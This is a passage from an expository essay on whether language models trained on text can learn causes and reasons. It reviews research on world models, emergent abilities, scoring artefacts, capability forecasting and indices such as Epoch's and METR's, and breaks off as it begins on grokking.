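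They also discussed an older experiment on insight, in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to hang a weight on one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord so that it moved, and many then found the answer within a minute. Most of them did not mention the hint when they explained how they got the idea, and some said that it had just dawned on them.

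A model trained on people's accounts of their reasons will learn what people usually say their reasons are. This is a serious defect if the system must infer what someone was thinking, and more text of the same kind would have the same defect. It matters less if the system must find what works. A step in a proof is valid or invalid regardless of what its author was thinking. If a programmer says she changed a program because it crashed on an empty list, that may not be why she changed it, but anyone can run the original program to check whether it crashes.

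## Whether trained models learn causes and reasons anyway

Some researchers have proved what any sufficiently competent system must have learned about causes, and others have examined what particular trained networks have learned.

Much of this work is about world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, since people use it for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Here it means a description, possibly hidden in a network's parameters, that can be used to compute how the environment will respond to an action. A causal model also covers what happens when someone interferes with the environment itself.

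### What broad competence requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) asked in *Robust agents learn causal world models* whether an agent could cope with changed circumstances without a causal model. In their set-up, an agent observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. Then the environment changes. Each basic change alters one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. Random mixtures of these changes are also allowed. The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions.

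They proved that, for almost every environment of this kind, the best decisions under all these changes determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the score. Decisions that fall slightly short of the best still determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions for every change.

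The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. In the two drug systems from the previous section, if everyone has to take the drug, all of them recover in system A but only half do in system B. An agent earns a point for each correct bet on whether a patient will recover. Suppose it learns that everyone will take the drug, but that a randomly chosen share s of the patients will then relapse for an unrelated reason. In system A the agent should bet on recovery until s reaches one half, whereas in system B it never gains by betting on recovery. If the bets switch at some share s, the recovery rate under forced treatment must be 1/(2(1 − s)), so a switch at 0.2 gives a rate of 0.625. The full proof uses many such mixtures to work out every link and probability.

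This supports premise 1 if "why" means what made an action work. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. A medical AI that performed as well as she did would need the same knowledge.

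But believers in scaling can also use the theorem to make their case. If a system copes with a wide enough range of changes, it has learned the causal model, however its developers trained it. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data does not identify, so the gap between seeing and doing remains.

The standard of competence is very high, because the agent has to handle changes to every variable that matters, including those it cannot observe. An agent that copes with fewer changes has probably learned only part of the model, though the paper states this as an expectation, without proof. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes most practical work. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to decisions that do affect the environment.

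A second theorem deals with new goals in an unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger". Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Then anyone who can query the agent can calculate an estimate P̂ with

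|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.75 for goals of two steps, a limit too loose to be useful, but at most 0.11 for 50 steps and 0.02 for 1,000. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must have the probability right to within 0.07 if it can pursue goals of 1,000 steps. For rare events, however, an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times the event's probability.

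This proof also relies on a switch in an agent's choice. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with unknown probability P. An observer gives it a choice of two goals for the next ten presses: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must choose with its first action, and a competent robot chooses the likelier goal. As the observer raises r from zero, the robot switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of openings. A switch at r = 3 means P is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more presses would narrow the range.

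The result does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. The worst-case guarantee also no longer holds if an agent completely fails even a few of the goals. To see how much this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, yet the average error of the recovered model was low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

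To reach new goals, an agent needs to predict what its actions lead to, but it doesn't need to know which of two things that change together causes the other. It does need to know this when the environment changes. A model's success at long tasks therefore doesn't prove causal understanding if the tasks changed only the goal and not the conditions.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it acts in, which favours later dates for AGI. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to learn while acting, only as fast as the world responds. Their proof covers only environments that the agent observes completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their surroundings.

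### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

A system trained on records can also find causes by running its own experiments, if it has learned how from the records. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), using a network trained purely by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new set of causes and effects. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best action. The network learned to predict the expert's actions.

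In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E, and the network now chose its own actions. It carried out the experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E so far, could have earned some of that reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with four such strategies, two of them based on correlations. The choices matched the expert's method significantly better than they matched any of the four.

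A second version had ten variables. Only five mattered in any episode, and a cue showed which five. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that had never come up in training.

Explanations in the training data made harder tasks possible. In a set of odd-one-out puzzles, the network worked from images and was also trained to produce verbal explanations. With this training, it learned to experiment in these puzzles too. Explanations helped even when two possible causes always occurred together in the training data, so that the actions alone could not show which one mattered. The brake-light experiments in the previous section had a similar problem.

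Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, the model from the work on scaling laws, which had only been pretrained. When its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network found the new link by intervening, and follow-up tests confirmed that observation alone was not enough. So premise 3 can be true of a particular cause missing from the records without being true of the method for finding it. But the training data was unusually good, with an endless supply of well-planned experiments by an expert that always drew the right conclusion. People seldom write down their experiments so completely.

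### The street map in a model of taxi routes

The most cited evidence on the other side is a study of routes through Manhattan, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Vafa, Chen and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They then trained networks with 89 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next turn. Each training example contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, but no map.

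Each of the three networks was trained on one kind of route: the shortest path, the shortest path after random changes to the street lengths (as if traffic varied), or random wandering. All three produced legal routes at least 96 per cent of the time. The one trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of intersections.

Two further tests gave different results. The first uses two routes that have reached the same intersection and are heading to the same destination, so the network should accept the same continuations for both. The second occasionally forces a random detour by replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one, and the network then has to reach the destination from there.

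| Training routes | Training tokens | Same-place score | Legal rides, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The second network had 14 times as much data as the first and many more parameters, yet it handled detours no better. This is good support for premise 3, because a driver who always takes the best route reveals little about the streets he avoids. The third network had the most data, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the kind of route from that of the amount of data. But Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games recovered much more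 of the game's structure than one trained on championship games.

They also drew the map implied by the third network's routes. It included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, and they concluded that even this network was very far from having learned the real map.

That conclusion has not held up. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's current position from that activity at least 90 per cent of the time. They then altered the activity to represent the taxi at another intersection, one move from the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections tested, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials, so it was using the map to choose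 its turns.

The mistakes arose because the network sometimes failed to track its current position. Training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, but those in the mapping test began a median of 32 moves away. Far into a long ride, the signal for the current position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

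Beckmann and colleagues did confirm the result for the other two kinds of training. In networks trained on shortest paths, with or without varied traffic, they could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of the intersections. Together, the two studies suggest that learning to predict can produce an accurate model of an environment if the data covers it widely, and that records of skilled behaviour alone may not cover it widely enough. They also show that it is risky to infer from a model's errors that it has learned no structure.

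### Orbits without gravitation

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained why, with a law that also applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would arrive at Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

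They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. This should take very few examples if the network had already worked out gravitation, but its predicted forces were inaccurate. To see what rule it was following, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's. The network seemed to rely on separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data.

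Their work on Othello suggests why. When they trained a network to output the board position, it often output a wrong position that had the same legal moves as the real one. To predict the next token, the network had needed to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and it had learned about as much of the board as that required. Likewise, a planet's position can be predicted without the force, so training for accurate predictions did little to make the network represent the force.

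Part of the test was harder than it looks, because when the sun is vastly heavier than the planets, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The recorded positions therefore contain very little information about one of the masses in Newton's law, whereas the comparison system that did recover the law received the masses directly. The missing information about mass cannot explain why the network's formulas got the effect of distance wrong, since distance can be calculated from the positions. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. The data was sufficient once the right assumptions were supplied, as we would expect from the theory of causal inference. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines which built-in assumptions make the difference.

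The usual objection to both studies is that they used small networks trained on one narrow kind of data for the experiment, whereas a language model is trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. This is a good objection to the conclusion that language models have learned no physics. It is weaker for discoveries that nobody has made yet, because no textbook covers them and the system would have to infer the law from observations by itself.

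### Testing language models for causal reasoning

Early results for language models were mixed. In 2023 they achieved the best accuracy yet on several tests of causal reasoning, but critics replied that the models were repeating causal facts from their training text. Vafa and colleagues tested 2024 models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Those models are now several generations old, and the results show only that a model could get the answers right without a consistent picture of the situation.

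Newer tests are designed to rule out recitation. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what frontier models can do without writing out intermediate steps, includes 5,250 questions about invented systems. In one, a substance called Dextranol becomes active when another, Rexvultane, is toxic, unless a nutrient blocks the effect. The model has to name the one change that would make Dextranol active. The question includes all the rules, and the names are fictional, so remembered facts don't help. In the hardest questions, the model must trace 15 steps backwards from the desired result.

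A model that does well on such questions can use a causal model it is given. Premise 3 concerns the harder task of working one out. Several tests come closer to that, including *ACED-Bench* (2026), on how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it, and *CausalDS* (2026), on causal reasoning by agents that analyse data. *CausalFlip* (2026) addresses the older worry that a model may judge causes by matching the meanings of words. A high score on any of these would be evidence against premise 3, but it would fall well short of showing the competence described in the Richens and Everitt theorem, which has to extend to every relevant change.

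### Adding the missing reasons to the data

If explanations help as much as they did in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, developers could try adding them to data that lacks them. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune trained an agent in a simulated world to imitate a demonstrator's actions and the thoughts that explained them, which a program had generated. The agent learned faster than one trained on actions alone, and its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks.

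Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied a similar idea to ordinary text in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025). They treat a written passage as the compressed result of a much longer process of thinking, and try to reconstruct that process:

1. A capable language model reads a passage of mathematical text and writes down thoughts that could have led to it.
2. The researchers insert these thoughts into the training data alongside the passage.
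3. A smaller model, with about a billion parameters, trains on the combined text by next-token prediction, so it learns to produce the thoughts as well as the passage.

The smaller model then solved 25.4 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7 per cent for a model trained on the same amount of raw text. Some of this gain must come from the capable model's knowledge of mathematics, which enters the data with the thoughts. Ruan and colleagues therefore also had the small model write its own thoughts. In each round, it wrote several candidates for each passage, the procedure favoured those that fitted the passage best, and the model trained on the result. It kept improving for at least three rounds.

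*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) does not require written thoughts in the data. Like the RLP method described earlier, it rewards a model for reasoning before predicting the next token. Here the model receives the reward when its prediction matches the actual text.

Like the other generated reasons described earlier, generated thoughts may fit a text well and still be wrong. The program that wrote the explanations for Lampinen and colleagues had access to the true cause in every episode, but a model that reconstructs the thinking behind a business decision has no access to what the decision-makers actually thought.

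## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Premise 4 is that more data will not bring the missing reasons in a sudden jump. We can't settle this by looking at a model's loss, because the loss falls smoothly and nobody can translate it into abilities. But scores on particular tasks have often jumped, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether those jumps are real, what causes them and whether anyone could have predicted them.

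### Flat curves that suddenly rise

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected the examples of emergent abilities that started the dispute. On tests of such an ability, models score near random guessing until they reach some size, beyond which scores rise well above it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the results of smaller models.

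They measured size mainly by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic, used in training. The table gives the scale at which several abilities first appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
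| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where many people are mistaken | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Some techniques became useful only in larger models. For example, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but made much larger models better at them. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* refers to a list of 137 emergent abilities.

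Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word senses, the task in the last row of the table. Its developers thought the design might be at fault and suggested training a similar model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. Google's PaLM then scored well above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 but about eight times as much computation. GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a flaw in the design, and anyone who infers from today's failures that scaling cannot supply a missing ability could be making the same mistake.

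However, Wei and colleagues did not plot abilities against the amount of training data, because many developers had trained every size of model on the same number of examples. Their curves therefore mostly show the effect of model size, whereas premise 4 is about adding text. They also thought some abilities might never emerge, particularly on tasks very unlike anything in the training data. If premise 2 is right, working out why people act as they do could be one of those tasks.

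### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

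| Probability that a step is right | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 makes three fifths fewer errors but still gets nine answers out of ten wrong. The improvement from 0.8 to 0.99 is smaller, but it takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is about 0.1 per cent has a 91 per cent chance of getting none right, which makes it appear to lack the ability completely.

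Schaeffer and colleagues put this in terms of model size. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, then the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about

exp(−(N/c)^α)^L

This curve can look like a sudden jump even though the underlying loss is smooth. The number of tokens that would need correcting, about L(1 − p), falls much more evenly. The formula treats errors as independent, which the paper acknowledges is false, but the paper uses it only to predict the general shape of the curves.

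"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models on multiplication of 2-digit numbers and addition of 4-digit numbers. The jump disappeared when wrong tokens were counted instead of wrong answers. It also disappeared under the original strict scoring when the test had many more questions, because even the smallest model then scored above chance. Only four model sizes were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, a gap wide enough that steady progress can look abrupt.

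Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model makes only one choice. Under the usual scoring, it gets a point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. A model that raises the right option from 20 to 24 per cent still scores zero if a wrong option has 26. The Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, reflects such progress. When Schaeffer and colleagues used it to rescore the LaMDA models on tasks with apparent jumps, the jumps disappeared.

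They also analysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Signs of emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods in use. In a hand-annotated list of claimed cases, more than 92 per cent came from two methods, the multiple-choice scoring described above and exact matching of the whole answer. Both methods are common, so some concentration is unsurprising. They add that with so many combinations of task, scoring method and model family, a few would show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 methods and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

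Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size, but the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly on single characters, but seemed to jump when the researchers counted only sets of several characters that were all classified correctly.

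These results show that scoring can create a jump, and did create some well-known ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models have no emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still flat, and had argued that strict scoring of final answers does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the scoring objection is mainly about predictability. If researchers could have predicted an ability by using a smoother measure, they lose one of the main reasons for calling it emergent.

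If the apparent leaps were gradual improvements that the tests missed, as the objection holds, then the models still gained the abilities, and gained them earlier than anybody thought. Some people take the objection as support for premise 4 because it means fewer sudden leaps, but someone who accepts it in full should expect fewer surprises from scaling, not fewer abilities. The strict score is also the one that matters for many purposes, because a bridge calculation with one wrong step out of ten is wrong.

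### Thresholds in the loss

If the objection is right, jumps should disappear under a smooth measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps that remained. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them at regular intervals on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against loss instead of model size.

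On eight of the sets, including trivia, reading comprehension and everyday common sense, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which has school maths problems. All three models began to improve at about the same loss.

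Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth measures. The probability that the models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of one quarter. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right ones. A smooth measure can therefore improve before models show any sign of the ability.

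The experiment also separates the effect of data from the effect of size. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All of them scored close to chance on the four hard sets. Yet the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the main experiment rose above chance after training on more text from the same corpus. So **more of the same data can bring a new ability without a larger model**. This is direct evidence against any version of premise 4 that rules this out in general.

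Their account also shows what a defender of premise 4 should claim. Suppose an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold η. With a fixed amount of data, the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the limit that larger and larger models approach and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability then appears at

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

As η approaches L∞, the necessary size grows without limit, and if η is below L∞, no model is large enough. More data lowers L∞, but not below the limit set by the unpredictability of the text itself. A defender of premise 4 has to argue that the threshold for understanding reasons is below that limit, or so close to it that there isn't enough text to reach the threshold. Nobody has measured such a threshold, so for now neither side can prove its case this way.

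The result has several limits. Loss depends on the mix of text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so the 2.2 threshold does not apply to another developer's models. Du and colleagues did not apply a smooth measure to the multi-step maths problems, so scoring may still explain that part of the pattern. They also warned that larger models might have no further thresholds to cross. Performance stopped being flat at a loss of 2.2 but then rose gradually, and a model just past that point still answered most exam questions wrongly.

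### Chance and the jump

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its data.

In the main experiment, small networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, some networks added the longer numbers well, others failed, and few fell in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where successes began to outnumber failures.

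Suppose a developer can afford only one training run at each of four increasing model sizes, where the chances of success are 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The average over many runs would rise in a straight line, but this developer has a 54 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump, with failure at every size below some point and success at every size above it. Another developer, using different random seeds, might see the jump at a different size.

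Scoring does not explain the two groups, which also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in each answer. That loss changes smoothly as the network's predictions change. They also found a true minimum size. Single-layer networks of any width never learned to add the longer numbers, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. At three layers, some runs suddenly began to succeed. The minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph of single runs would have overstated it.

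Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the researchers instead used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last layers to random values and trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture.

| Model | MMLU share of the training data | Result over 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most runs near zero |
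| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near zero, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | All runs at about 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All runs at about 25% or above |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the runs near zero had failed to produce a valid choice. The successful runs had mainly learned the format of the questions, though some had also recovered part of the knowledge. This is much less than learning to reason about causes, and it suggests that some published jumps on MMLU come from models learning the question format. The format cannot fully explain the results of Du and colleagues, though, because scores on their reading-comprehension test rose from the start despite a similar multiple-choice format.

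Zhao and colleagues' results count against both the view that sudden jumps in ability are a mirage and the view that a skill appears at a particular model size. Each model either had the skill or lacked it, so the jump was real. But size changed only the odds that a model had the skill, so it is misleading to talk about the size at which a skill appears. A larger model and a larger share of relevant data had much the same effect, but that share came from adding exam questions, which is different from adding more data of every kind.

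### What else can produce a jump

When a new model can suddenly do something its predecessor could not, its developers have usually changed several things at once. The scaling argument depends on which change produced the new ability.

The kind of data often matters more than the amount. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion) scored close to random guessing, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training computation did better. Possible reasons include more computer code and more languages in PaLM's data, and a different way of representing digits. Nobody has tested these separately, because each test would require another very expensive training run. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA-13B, trained on more and better-filtered text, similarly beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

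New training methods have moved the thresholds too. At first, fine-tuning on instructions seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of much larger ones. These cases count against premise 5, which rules out other methods, but they don't show what more data would have done.

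So a jump between two commercial models is weak evidence for or against premise 4. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only one thing, such as Du and colleagues' work with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But those experiments used small models and tested abilities that developers already knew how to produce.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Once models do better than chance at a task, researchers can often predict fairly accurately how larger ones will do. Prediction is harder when every existing model is still guessing, but Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning can provide some information even then. A weak model fine-tuned on examples of a task starts to succeed earlier in its development than it would from instructions and a few examples alone. The more examples it gets, the earlier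 this happens.

Snell and colleagues turned this into a forecast:

1. They took saved copies of OpenLLaMA models from different points in training, each with its own loss, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data D, they estimated the loss E at which the score begins to rise above guessing.
3. They fitted the curve E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C, where k, a and C are constants.
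4. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

They tried this on four sets of questions, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger models had already shown the ability. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value each time, and often much closer. In some cases, the forecast was right even though the strongest model used to make it had used only a quarter of the computation that the ability required. They also confirmed that the jump remained under a smooth measure on two of the sets.

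This is real progress, but it gives only a short warning. PaLM used eight times as much computation as GPT-3, so a forecast made at GPT-3's scale that extended to only four times the computation would not have reached PaLM's ability to distinguish word senses. An error of 0.1 also matters more for larger models. At Chinchilla's size, ten times the data lowers the loss by only 0.043, so with that error forecasters could not tell whether an ability was one generation away or several. If Zhao and colleagues are right, forecasters also have to predict the chance that a run succeeds, as well as the score of a successful one.

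For the argument about reasons, the main obstacle is that the method requires a few hundred worked examples of the ability. Researchers have such examples for exam questions but not for the kind of insight Newman described, because people seldom record how they reached an idea. So wherever premise 2 is true, it also makes the missing ability hard to forecast.

### The average over many tasks

Measures that combine many tasks show much steadier progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale by fitting one number to each model, its capability C, and two to each benchmark, its difficulty D and its slope s. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

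1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Scores are in arbitrary units, which Epoch fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. According to Epoch's undated post *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

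The index has one reported break, in April 2024. According to the undated post, the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since then, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held without clearly increasing again. The change came a few months before OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. Reinforcement learning may explain part of it, but the timing alone can't prove that. Although the index has risen faster since the break, it shows no sudden jump of the kind that Wei and colleagues found in single tasks.

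METR's 50 per cent time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

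The arithmetic of the ten-step task helps explain how the horizon can grow so quickly. If any wrong step ruins the task, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right succeeds half of the time on tasks of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds half of the time on tasks of 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step makes the horizon ten times as long. Models can notice and correct some of their errors, so the relation is less exact in practice, but the arithmetic shows that the horizon can grow rapidly without a new kind of understanding.

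Time horizon estimates for the latest models are uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview reached METR's 16-hour limit, so its estimate is only a lower bound and doesn't show whether progress has sped up, slowed down or stayed on trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

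An average can rise smoothly even if each ability appears suddenly. If 100 abilities each appear all at once, but at 100 different model sizes, the average rises by one percentage point at a time. The S-shaped curve in Epoch's index has the same effect. A benchmark with a steep slope could go from 5 to 95 per cent while the index rises by 15 points, or about a year's progress at the recent rate. Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games published by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation reported a best score below 1 per cent in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and 62.7 per cent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), while Epoch's index rose at roughly its usual pace.

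The steady averages that forecasters cite against sudden breakthroughs would therefore look much the same if breakthroughs in single abilities were common. But past jumps do not show that the next ability will appear either, since the lists contain only abilities that did. Dozens of BIG-Bench tasks were still beyond every model when Wei and colleagues wrote, and the flat curves did not distinguish the tasks that models would soon master from any they never would. Averages cannot show whether a missing ability will ever appear, because an ability that no model has, or that no benchmark tests, contributes nothing to them.

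## Sudden learning within a training run

Comparing finished models shows that an ability has appeared, but not what happened inside the network when it did. Researchers have therefore examined single networks as they train to find out whether a learner ever has something like an insight. The best-studied case resembles the one Gwern imagined, in which a network replaces a memorised table of sums with a method of addition.

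### Memorising first, generalising much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, counting past 96 returns to 0, as on a clock face, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not tell from the symbols that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half of the table's 9,312 equations and tested it on the rest.

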